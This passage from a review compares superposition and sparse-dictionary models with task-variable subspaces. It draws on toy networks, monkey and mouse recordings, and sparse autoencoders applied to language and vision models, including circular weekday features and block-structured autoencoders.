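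The match is less clear for decisions and cues. A binary choice meets both definitions, because a classifier can detect "left" and a linear function can return +1 or −1. The distinction between these definitions also differs from the one between sparse and dense features, since a feature in the original toy model is usually absent but has a graded strength when present. Prieto and colleagues suggest that one representation may combine both kinds of feature, so that a city's vector would carry its identity and its coordinates. Graded task variables therefore correspond well to value-coding features, but task variables as a whole do not.

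The difference matters when editing activations, because doubling the activity along a presence-coding direction can mean that the property is more strongly present, whereas doubling a cosine gives either a different position on the circle or a number that isn't a possible cosine.

### What "task richness" combines

If task-variable subspaces and overcomplete sparse dictionaries are one model in two regimes, a richer task should move a network from a few shared axes to many overlapping directions. But a task can become richer in several ways, and the effect in the toy models depends on which.

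| What increases, with the rest held fixed | Effect in the toy models |
|---|---|
| Sparsity of the features | More features per dimension, with overlapping directions |
| Correlation between features | Features share principal components if space is short |
| Number of features | Hardly any change in the number kept, once d is far above m |
| Width m | Proportionally more features kept, until each has its own direction |
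| Weight decay | Independent features drop out, while correlated ones share directions |

These quantities are hard to vary separately with real data. When Prieto and colleagues used larger chunks of text, each input contained more words, so the features became less sparse. Fewer principal components were also needed to explain 95% of the variance. A linear readout could then reproduce more of the network's output, but we can't tell from this experiment which of the two changes was responsible.

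A task with many possible combinations isn't necessarily rich. If the combinations come from a few independent parts, training can still produce a few nearly orthogonal subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes language-model-style networks trained on data from five independent sources, where tracking each source takes three numbers. A joint representation of all five would have 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, but after training the network used about two dimensions for each source. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14 and their union had 12, so they overlapped only slightly.

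Adding tasks can make a representation simpler. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), recurrent networks learned many classification tasks that all depended on the same fixed set of underlying variables. With more tasks, the learned representation generalised better to inputs outside the training distribution. The median r² on those inputs reached 0.96, compared with 0.97 on inputs within the distribution.

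The amount of training also affects how many dimensions a network uses. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) calculates which population code is best for a linear readout learning new tasks from limited examples. The best code starts out low-dimensional and gains dimensions as the number of examples grows. The theory predicts that activity mostly encodes the most informative variables early in training and adds the others later, even though the task stays the same.

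The effect of making the dot experiment richer therefore depends on what is added. Adding ten variables that each have a value on every trial would increase the number of features but not their sparsity, so a network with enough dimensions should use more separate axes. Using photographs that each contain a few of many possible objects would add features that are sparse and correlated. Only the photographs would create conditions similar to those that produce superposition in the toy models.

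### How far the toy models support two regimes

The autoencoder shows that one architecture with one loss can produce either a few shared axes or many overlapping directions. A single network can also fit both descriptions, depending on which inputs one examines. For example, an autoencoder can represent four nonnegative features in a plane. Features 1 and 2 occur only in task A and have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Features 3 and 4 occur only in task B and have the opposite directions, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Because opposed features never occur together, the ReLU readout recovers all four exactly, even if every feature is active on every trial of its own task. Someone who recorded only task A would find two orthogonal axes and no sign of superposition.

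Training can make the features within a correlated set orthogonal to each other even when they share axes with features from another set. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with three dimensions on two sets of three correlated features. Often, each axis ended up with a feature from one set at one end and a feature from the other set at the opposite end. In a larger network, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal although the network as a whole had superposition. They suggest that methods such as PCA might therefore be safe on a narrow range of inputs. This is the best support in the toy models for the idea that a simple task exposes only a few columns of W. The idea could be tested in brains by recording the same neurons in unrelated tasks and checking whether the axes overlap.

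There is weaker evidence that the prefrontal cortex uses few axes because its task variables are dense. In the toy model, dense features get few axes because the network runs out of dimensions and does not represent the rest. Mante and colleagues had four task variables and hundreds of recorded signals, so the variables did not have to share dimensions. A toy network with as many dimensions as features can give each feature its own direction, however sparse the features are. Four separable axes would therefore be expected in such an experiment whether the variables were dense or sparse.

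The toy models also don't explain why prefrontal neurons are mixed. The basic autoencoder has no ReLU in its middle layer, so its individual units have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues trained another network with ReLU units in the middle to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. With dense features, each neuron represented a single feature, and mixed neurons appeared only as the features became sparse. Prefrontal neurons are mixed even though the task variables are dense, so their mixing must have another cause.

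Much of the detail may also depend on the particular model. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams, which map when each solution appears, and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks but are much less sure about the geometric shapes. Most of these models also reconstruct every feature from a noiseless code, whereas neurons in the brain are noisy and an animal can ignore any feature that doesn't affect what it does next. One could test whether sparsity still matters under those conditions by training noisy networks to act on a fixed set of variables and changing only how often each variable is present.

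## How brain recordings change as stimuli and tasks grow richer

If task-variable subspaces and overcomplete sparse dictionaries are one model in two regimes, richer experiments should reveal more directions in brain activity, and perhaps more feature directions than neurons. Recordings do show more directions when researchers present more stimuli, but it is much harder to determine whether feature directions outnumber neurons.

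### How a simple task limits the dimension

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, asked why a few dimensions usually capture most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. They proposed that the tasks are often too simple to evoke more complex activity. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, expressed this argument as a bound on dimensionality and tested it. In the 20 experiments they surveyed, on insects, rodents and monkeys, 12 dimensions or fewer captured a large share of the variance, even with hundreds of recorded units.

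The argument starts with a monkey reaching for a single target. The reach lasts a time T, and the average pattern of activity needs a correlation time τ to change appreciably. A trajectory that can't turn faster than this has time to explore at most √(2/π) · T/τ dimensions, or about 0.8 T/τ. If the monkey also reaches in other directions around a circle, the same reasoning applies to the angle. Reaches less than a correlation angle Δ apart evoke similar patterns, so at any one moment the limit is about 0.8 · 2π/Δ. The limit for the whole task is the product of the two, which Gao and colleagues call the neural task complexity (NTC):

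NTC = √(2/π)(T/τ) × √(2/π)(2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ).

Every further task parameter multiplies the NTC by its range divided by its correlation length, up to a constant. With M recorded neurons, the dimension D of the trial-averaged activity can't exceed the smaller of the two limits:

D ≤ min(M, NTC).

The participation ratio is D = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …), where v₁, v₂, … are the variances along the principal components. Ten equal variances give D = 10, and one dominant variance gives D close to 1.

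Gao and colleagues applied the bound to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions. The average reach took 600 ms.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded units | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation time τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation angle Δ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Limit from time alone | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Limit from angle alone | 2.8 | 2.6 |
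| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimension D | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The task therefore limits the dimension far more than the number of neurons does. If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, even a recording of all 500 million or so neurons in the motor cortex could not exceed 10.5 dimensions for monkey H. When Gao and colleagues discarded up to two thirds of monkey H's neurons and half of monkey G's, the dimension hardly changed. It grew when they analysed longer stretches of movement, as the bound predicts.

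They conclude that the activity is as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allow. That is a generous reading of the full dataset, where D reaches only 68% of the limit in one monkey and 53% in the other. The NTC depends on the brain as well as the task, because τ and Δ come from the neural responses. An area that distinguished more finely between reaches would have a smaller Δ and therefore a higher limit.

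For P separate stimuli with no smooth path between them, the NTC is P. Subtracting the mean response removes one dimension, so the 12 conditions of the vibration task allow at most 11 dimensions at any moment. The analysis would find a few subspaces whether the prefrontal cortex carries ten features or ten million. *How the brain might work* (2017) also concludes that low-dimensional signals "may be an artifact of overly simple tasks".

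We can learn something about the circuit when the dimension of its activity is far below both the NTC and the number of neurons. Gao and colleagues give the example of a fast network whose connections amplify activity in a few dimensions and suppress it in the rest. Activity that is smooth but otherwise random instead reaches the limit set by these two numbers.

### Thousands of images

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues used a much richer set of stimuli. They showed awake mice about 2,800 natural images, twice each, while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. The variance along the nth principal component fell as 1/n. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the 1/n pattern persisted after Stringer and colleagues removed that spectrum from the images.

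They interpreted the pattern as a compromise between carrying information and keeping the representation smooth. A population carries the most information if all components have equal variance. But if the variance falls more slowly than 1/n, the representation is not smooth, so very similar images can evoke very different responses. A 1/n spectrum would then be the flattest that keeps the representation smooth.

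The dimension grew with the size of the stimulus set. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyses these data and reports a dimension of about 30 for sets of 32 images or gratings and about 1,000 for the 2,800 images. The dimension can't exceed 31 with 32 stimuli, so the small sets nearly reached their limit. Using only those sets would not have revealed the other 970 or so dimensions.

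The shape of the spectrum is in dispute. Stringer and colleagues estimated it with cross-validated PCA, which finds the principal axes of the responses, then measures how much the responses to the two presentations of each image covary along each axis. Noise that is independent between presentations cancels on average. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, point out that noise can still affect the choice of axes. Suppose the signal has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and noise adds variance 9 along the second. The total variances are 4 and 10, so the method ranks the second axis first and returns a signal spectrum of 1, 4 instead of 4, 1.

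Pospisil and Pillow estimate the spectrum of signal variances without choosing axes. They first estimate the average of the variances, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, using formulas that remain unbiased when recordings are noisy or stimuli are few. They then look for a spectrum with the same averages. In simulations with a known power law, this method recovered the correct exponent, while cross-validated PCA gave one that was too low.

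A single power law did not fit the seven original recordings, but a broken power law did, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest. Neither exponent is close to the critical value of 1. Under the broken law, 357 components are needed to reach 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. But the participation ratio is 1.68 times higher than under the 1/n law, because it depends mostly on the largest variances and the first ten are more equal under the broken law.

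Pospisil and Pillow describe ten dominant components that carry about 30% of the variance. A 1/n law over 10,000 components also puts 30% of the variance in the first ten, so that share can't distinguish it from the broken law. The two laws differ more over the first hundred components, which by a rough calculation from the average exponents carry about 64% of the variance under the broken law and 53% under the 1/n law. The estimate for the tail also depends on the assumed shape of the spectrum, because large variances dominate the averages of squares and higher powers. The 1/n law now looks doubtful, but a few hundred dimensions are still far more than any of the task experiments revealed.

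Evidence from other species doesn't settle the dispute. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in macaques, but it used only 166 neurons and relied on cross-validated PCA. In humans, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that most earlier work examined only the leading dimensions and so missed the overall structure of the code.

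Richer stimuli also make it hard again to tell what the features represent. Some of the leading components in the mouse data respond to the orientation or spatial frequency of the image, as classic models of visual neurons predict. Others don't fit those models, which often explain less than a quarter of the variance of the first component. These components carry a reliable signal (on average, the first ten have a signal-to-noise ratio 7.7 times that of a single neuron), but nobody knows what they represent. A principal component also may not correspond to a single feature, because PCA makes its axes orthogonal and ranks them by variance alone.

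### Does the dimension keep growing with more neurons?

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged up to a million individual neurons across the cortex at once. They report that the dimension of the activity keeps growing as they include more neurons, with no sign of a limit. This seems to contradict the motor-cortex data, in which the dimension hardly depended on the number of neurons.

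But the NTC limits only the average response to each condition of a fixed task. Simultaneous recordings also capture the moment-to-moment variation that averaging removes. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that the dimension of activity in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, and that it grew faster between trials, when there was no stimulus, than during stimuli.

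The answer also depends on how one measures dimension. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from recordings to larger local populations and finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The formula for the ratio shows why. If N neurons have equal variances and the average squared correlation between pairs is r², then

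D = N / (1 + (N − 1)r²).

For a typical correlation of 0.1, r² is 0.01. The dimension is then about 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. But this extrapolation assumes that the correlations stay the same as the population grows. A recording that spreads to distant areas would probably include many pairs with weaker correlations, which would raise the limit. A count of all components with a reliable signal can also keep increasing after the participation ratio levels off, because weak components barely affect the ratio. Both reports could therefore be correct.

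### Why high dimension is not overcompleteness

Even if the dimension of activity grew without bound, this would not show that the brain uses an overcomplete dictionary, because that dimension can't exceed the number of neurons. A population could carry a million features in 10,000 dimensions, and PCA would find at most 10,000 components.

The spectrum can't reveal the extra features either. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the covariance of the responses is σ²WWᵀ. For the three directions at 120° in a plane, WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the responses have variance 1.5σ² in every direction. Two uncorrelated variables on orthogonal axes, each with variance 1.5σ², produce the same covariance. The same holds for any number of evenly spread directions, so m dense variables and a much larger number of sparse features can both produce a flat spectrum.

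The two cases differ in the shape of the cloud of responses. If the three features are rarely active together, most points lie along three rays from the origin, whereas two dense variables spread the points over the whole plane. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it can't detect this difference. Sparse coding can, because it represents each response separately with a few directions. The high dimension found by Stringer and colleagues shows that the visual cortex carries many more variables than a simple task reveals, but it doesn't show that those variables share dimensions.

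### Several tasks in the same animal

Adding tasks also enriches an experiment. The population could handle a new task with directions it already uses for an old one, or it could add new ones. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, trained two macaques on three tasks and recorded the same sites during all three within a session. In two of the tasks, the monkey had to attend to one of four locations and release a bar when that location brightened. The cue appeared at the location itself in one of these tasks and near the centre of the screen in the other. In the third task, the monkey had to remember a location and look at it after a delay.

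The recordings came from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region involved in attention and eye movements, with 576 channels over 12 sessions. Mouille and colleagues ran dPCA with task and location as the variables and found two task components. One distinguished the attention tasks from the memory task, and the other the two attention tasks from each other. They also found an interaction between task and location, so the population represented location partly in the same way in every task and partly in a way specific to each.

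Mouille and colleagues describe a two-dimensional state that identifies the task, but with three tasks, the task part of the average response can't have more than two dimensions at any moment. The tasks also differed in ways other than the mental process involved. In the memory task, which came last in every session, the monkeys responded with an eye movement and saw no landmarks during the delay. Mouille and colleagues subtracted each channel's activity just before the cue on every trial, which removes slow shifts in firing rate but not slow changes in how strongly the neurons respond.

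An interaction between location and task doesn't show how much one task reuses from another. If location and task replace the stimulus and the decision in the earlier two-variable example, location has the direction u + w in one task and u − w in the other. These directions are the same if w = 0 and orthogonal if w is as long as u. In between, dPCA returns both a location component and an interaction, so one has to compare the lengths of u and w. Training a decoder on location in one task and testing it in the other would measure the overlap more directly.

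Overlap between tasks can also reflect either reuse or superposition. If "left" has the same direction in both tasks, they reuse one feature, which adds no column to W. If the direction for "left" in one task also carries an unrelated property in the other, such as the colour of an object, two features are in superposition on one axis, as in toy networks where features that never occur together share a dimension. Mouille and colleagues' tasks all depend on location, so they are well suited to finding reuse but not superposition.

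If the brain builds complex tasks out of parts it already has, we would expect reuse. Mouille and colleagues note that direct evidence of this from prefrontal recordings remains scarce. Their results show that the brain reuses some of the location code and adapts the rest, which is compatible with that idea but could also happen if the idea were wrong.

### Sparse dictionaries for brain data

Experimenters can't list every variable in thousands of natural images, so an unsupervised method seems the obvious choice. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues developed an automated measure of how interpretable a direction in activation space is, and applied it to artificial networks and to brain recordings of responses to images. They found directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons and took this as evidence that the brain may use superposition. The finding is good evidence that single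 neurons mix features, but only weak evidence for superposition, because orthogonal features rotated away from the neuron axes would give the same result.

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), Freeman, Shamash and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse saw or did from the activity of its visual cortex. POYO+ had been trained on brain recordings from 256 mice. They fitted 192 latents, of which 20 could be active at once, to the 64-dimensional output of the transformer's last attention layer. They then tested the autoencoder on moving gratings with eight directions and five speeds of flicker.

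| | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for direction and for flicker (chance 12.5% and 20%) | about 45% | above 40% |
| Variance explained in running speed | about 0.57 | about 0.52 |
| Share of grating conditions that activate a typical unit | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The latents are more selective than the transformer's own units, and switching off those associated with a variable impaired the model's handling of that variable. This selectivity is partly built in, because at most 20 of the 192 latents can be active on any input. Freeman and colleagues also determined each latent's preferred gratings from the model's predictions, which are wrong more than half the time, rather than from the gratings the mouse saw.

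Some latents were selective for the genetic type of the recorded neurons, which POYO+ was never trained to predict. Running dPCA with direction and flicker as the variables would have produced no component for genetic type. The main attraction of an unsupervised dictionary is that it can find variables the analyst didn't specify, although Freeman and colleagues still needed the genetic labels to interpret those latents.

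The dictionary describes one layer of the transformer decoder rather than the mouse's brain. Its 192 latents outnumber the layer's 64 dimensions, but the visual cortex has vastly more neurons than the layer has dimensions. The layer also combines the neural data with information about which prediction the model has to make. The large number of latents therefore isn't evidence about whether features outnumber neurons in the brain.

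*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier study by Murphy and colleagues (2012), which compared a sparse, nonnegative description of word meanings with an ordinary low-dimensional one. The two predicted brain scans and human behaviour about equally well, but the sparse description scored 92% on a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, compared with 46% for the ordinary one. This suggests that a sparse description is more useful for making an inventory of readable features, though not for predicting brain activity.

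### A framework for brains and networks

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines three existing lines of research. Identifiability theory concerns when a network must recover the variables that generated its data. It implies that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify inputs represents these variables linearly. Compressed sensing then gives conditions under which sparse coding can separate variables that share dimensions. Because no one knows the true variables, the last step is to test whether the recovered features make sense to people.

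The 2025 version illustrates the linear step with images. Adding a vision network's response to an elephant and its response to a pink ball gives approximately its response to an image of both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's responses but not in the raw pixels. Klindt and colleagues call this superposition, following a definition by Smolensky (1990) that requires only that responses add. Responses would also add in an orthogonal code with one axis for "elephant" and another for "pink ball". Additivity therefore supports the equation h = Wf, which both models share, but doesn't show that W has more columns than rows.

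The steps also need different assumptions. The linear step requires the variables to be recoverable from the responses. A linear map into fewer dimensions allows this only for a restricted set of inputs, such as sparse ones, so sparsity is a separate assumption. The theory describes networks trained to classify, and nobody knows how closely learning in the brain resembles that training. The framework shows how the parts could fit together, but researchers would still have to test each part on recordings.

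*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, which shares an author with the framework, explicitly assumes superposition and derives what would follow for comparisons between brains and networks. Researchers often make such comparisons with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of inputs that evoke similar responses in one system also do so in the other.

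Under superposition, this score depends on how each system arranges its features as well as on which features it has. If two systems represent the same n uncorrelated features along random, unrelated directions in m dimensions, the expected score is about m/(m + n + 1). With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is only 0.09, even though the features are identical. Two systems that share only half of their 1,000 features but have 400 dimensions each would have a higher expected score, 0.14. A low score between a brain and a network could therefore mean that they have different features or that they arrange the same features differently.

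Replacing the units with sparse latents should remove the second possibility, and several studies have tried this. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different random starting points. With 16 or 32 units, the networks' latents matched each other much better than their units did. With eight units the match got worse, perhaps because the two networks kept different features. In image networks, latents also predicted another network's units and human brain scans better than the original units did.

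These gains have more than one possible explanation. Longon and colleagues' matching score pairs individual units, so rotating one network's axes lowers the score, and undoing the rotation raises it even without superposition. Linear regression is not sensitive to rotation, but it benefits from more predictors and from nonlinear ones, and a sparse autoencoder provides both. Longon and colleagues used untrained autoencoders as a control in the toy experiment, and such controls are just as important for brain data.

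Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched individual latents of vision networks to voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but each person's average across voxels was between 0.20 and 0.29, even though the researchers chose the best latent for each voxel from all layers of six networks. The matches show that some latents respond to the same images as some patches of cortex. Because each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, this method can't reveal how the neurons in a patch share features.

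### What limits a test on real neurons

A direct test would fit a dictionary to the neurons themselves and check whether it needs more features than there are neurons. Noise is one obstacle. Gao and Ganguli derived a rough condition for recovering a K-dimensional signal from single trials, which is that M, P and the signal-to-noise ratio times √(MP) must all exceed K. With M = 10,000 neurons and P = 2,800 images, √(MP) is about 5,300, so a 1,000-dimensional signal would need a ratio of at least 0.19. The weak components in the tail of the spectrum are harder to recover than this suggests, because they carry much less variance than the leading ones.

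The number of stimuli is a more serious limit. An overcomplete dictionary for 10,000 neurons has more than 10,000 latents, but the experiment used only 2,800 images. The trivial dictionary with one latent per image would therefore fit the average responses perfectly. Researchers can run a language model on as much text as they like, but a mouse can view only a limited number of images in a session. They could reduce the recording to a few hundred components and fit a few thousand latents to those, but then the dictionary would be overcomplete only because they had discarded dimensions.

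Recording only a fraction of the neurons can produce the same illusion. Suppose a brain area has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 features in orthogonal, randomly oriented directions, so there is no superposition. If we record 100 of the neurons, all 10,000 features still affect the recorded activity, but their directions now lie in 100 dimensions, and the cosine between any two is typically about 0.1. A perfect method would correctly find 100 times as many features as dimensions in the recording, even though the brain area has as many dimensions as features.

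Recording only a sample of neurons can also hide features. Gao and colleagues show that if activity is randomly oriented relative to the neurons, a small sample preserves the geometry of the whole population, and the number of neurons required grows only with the logarithm of the NTC. They warn that this fails if each activity pattern involves few neurons. For example, if a feature affects only 10 of the 10,000 neurons, a random sample of 100 misses all 10 about 90% of the time. More trials or images would not correct either error.

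## Models whose features are themselves subspaces

dPCA describes activity with one block of directions for each task variable, whereas a sparse dictionary treats every direction as a separate feature. Both are special cases of a model in which each feature has its own subspace:

h = B₁z₁ + B₂z₂ + … + B_G z_G.

B_g is an m × b_g matrix whose columns span the subspace of feature g, and z_g lists the feature's b_g coordinates in that subspace. When feature g is absent, all of its coordinates are zero. Fitting this model requires finding which features are present and where each one lies in its subspace.

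Kobak and colleagues fit the case of this model in which there are a few blocks, all active on every trial, whose widths add up to at most m. A sparse dictionary is the case in which the blocks have one column each, outnumber the dimensions, and are active only a few at a time. The model also allows everything in between, such as thousands of blocks with a few columns each and twenty blocks active on any one input.

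Blocks can be in superposition too. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) cites a condition for recovering the active ones. Let μ be the largest cosine between directions in two different blocks. If the analyst knows the blocks and there is no noise, a greedy algorithm finds the s active blocks exactly whenever s < ½(1 + 1/μ). For μ = 0.1, the condition allows up to five active blocks. The coefficients within an active block aren't sparse, so the active blocks together can't have more columns than the space has dimensions.

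### A variable on a circle

The day of the week is a simple example of a two-dimensional feature. If the days are numbered t = 0 to 6, the vectors z = (cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7)) form the corners of a regular heptagon. A block with two columns represents z as one feature. The length of z is 1 whenever the text mentions a day of the week, and its angle identifies the day.

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction with a nonnegative activation. Four latents could cover the positive and negative halves of the two axes, but most days would then need two active latents, and the total activation would average about 1.27. With one latent per day, the total is 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours seven latents over four, for the same reason that it merges base64 with its subtypes. More generally, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when responses are spread evenly over a circle or sphere and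 the penalty is not too strong, adding any other direction in the subspace to a set of orthogonal axes that already span it lowers the ideal L1 loss.

This proof doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, but limiting the number of active latents can also divide the circle among many latents. Suppose the variable is continuous, like the time of the week, and only one latent can be active for it. With N evenly spaced latents, the error can reach sin(π/N) times the length of the response. Keeping it below 5% takes 63 latents, and below 1% takes 315. For a feature that fills d dimensions, with k latents active at once, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of latents grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the relative error. Once k reaches d, d axes are enough.

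### Circular features in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. It calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the feature's coordinates can split them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude would be independent, and separate directions for each breed of dog would never be active together.

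By this definition, both shapes from the small experiment with a stimulus and a decision are reducible. The rectangle reduces to two independent axes. The tetrahedron reduces to exclusive conditions, because it is a simplex, and Engels and colleagues' example of exclusive parts is a code with one feature at each corner of a simplex. A circle reduces in neither way. Its two coordinates are not independent, because the cosine determines the sine up to its sign, and it does not split into exclusive conditions, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

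Real data never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The second is the largest share of points in a narrow band around any line. Seven equally frequent days score at least 2/7 on the second, because a line passes through any two points. A variable with few values therefore always looks somewhat reducible on this score.

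To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt the responses from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and twentieth-century years formed circles in the right order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, but the months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The scores can therefore help find such features, although the researchers had identified these three by eye.

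They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing. So finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

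For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the response to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's response. The plane from the grouped latents of layer 8 in Mistral also worked. It gave the new answer an advantage of 2.01 over the original in the model's raw scores, slightly less than the 2.58 from a circle fitted directly to that layer's responses. Two layers earlier, the plane from the latents still gave an advantage of 2.32, while the fitted circle gave none.

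Seven separate directions in the same plane could explain these swaps equally well, but two other results favour a single circular feature. When Engels and colleagues moved the response to arbitrary points in the plane, the answer followed the angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" also produced responses shifted towards Sunday. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

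### Learning the blocks directly

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) learns blocks from the start instead of grouping latents afterwards. Its encoder computes r coordinates for each of K blocks, keeps all the coordinates of the s blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the response. SASA does not penalize individual coordinates.

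Another term in the loss sums the singular values of each block's map from response to reconstruction. A map that reproduces a plane has two singular values of 1, so a single block for the weekday plane adds 2 to this term, while seven one-dimensional blocks add 7. The term therefore favours the plane, whereas the L1 penalty, which depends on how active the latents are rather than on the size of the dictionary, favours the seven latents.

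Dalili and Mahdavi prove a recovery guarantee for a single feature that varies uniformly over a sphere in a d-dimensional subspace (for d = 2, a circle). The guarantee requires that each block has at least d columns, that only one block can be active, and that the penalty is small enough. Every optimal solution then uses the same block for almost all responses, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem doesn't cover noise or several features at once, and training may not reach the optimum.

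The restriction to one feature is important because the limit of s active blocks favors putting unrelated features in the same block, where two active features count as one block instead of two. In synthetic data, the blocks that matched one-dimensional features used about 7.1 dimensions without the singular-value term and still used 4.2 with it. One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, although Engels and colleagues found separate groups for the first three in the same model.

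For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi gave SASA 4,096 blocks of six columns, with 20 blocks active at a time. They gave conventional autoencoders the same total number of columns and active values. The table compares SASA with the best conventional autoencoder on each measure.

| Measure | SASA | Best conventional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
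| Absorption, concept families such as weekdays (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first-letter result is the most convincing because that test scores single coordinates in every model, whereas the concept-family test scores a whole SASA block against individual latents. With two columns per block instead of six, SASA's concept-family score worsened to 43.4%, close to the best conventional result, while its average first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The test of family members also puts conventional autoencoders at a disadvantage. It gives them up to six latents but selects those that best detect the whole family, which may not be the ones that distinguish its members.

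The blocks affect what a model writes. When a prompt called for a month as the next word, removing a response's component in the month block lowered Mistral 7B's probability of a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. When a prompt didn't call for a month, adding a vector from the block raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%.

### Blocks for visual concepts

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply the same idea to vision models. They assume that a response is a sum of a few points, each from a curved, low-dimensional shape within its own subspace. They argue that a sparsity rule should depend only on a block's norm, because the choice of columns within a subspace is arbitrary. The first of their three methods keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. The second does the same but requires orthogonal columns within each block and uses the same directions for reading and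 rebuilding. The third shrinks every block's norm by a fixed amount and drops the blocks that reach zero.

In synthetic data with known circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching block explained an average of 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The gap is largely due to the test's design, which matches each shape to a single autoencoder latent, and a single latent can't reproduce a circle. Grouping the latents first, as Engels and colleagues do, would be fairer.

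Description length is a better basis for comparison than reconstruction, since wider blocks always reconstruct more. Fel and colleagues count the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary. Using blocks greatly reduces the bits needed to specify what is active. With the sizes that Dalili and Mahdavi used, specifying 20 of 4,096 blocks takes about 179 bits, while specifying 120 of 24,576 latents takes about 1,089. For DINOv3, a large vision model, Fel and colleagues found that the total was lowest with two to four columns per block, and lower than with one column at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. However, the dictionary's bits are divided among all the responses, so extra columns add little to the total.

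They also conclude that visual concepts have about three dimensions on average, because the blocks' stable rank stayed near 3 even when each block had 16 columns. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction, so it gives little weight to weaker directions and can be well below the number of dimensions a block uses. In InceptionV1, an older vision model they also analyzed, different neurons respond to curves of different orientations. Conventional latents also divide the orientations among them, but a single block covered all 360°. Its response to a rotating curve was a sum of waves, of which those repeating every 360°, 180° and 120° carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each wave traces a loop in its own plane, so the block uses at least six dimensions, but its stable rank is only about 3.4 if the variance is even within each plane.

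The curve block also shows that a variable's dimension doesn't determine how many columns its block needs. Orientation is a single angle, but the network represents it in at least six dimensions. A two-column block would have captured at most 59% of the variance.

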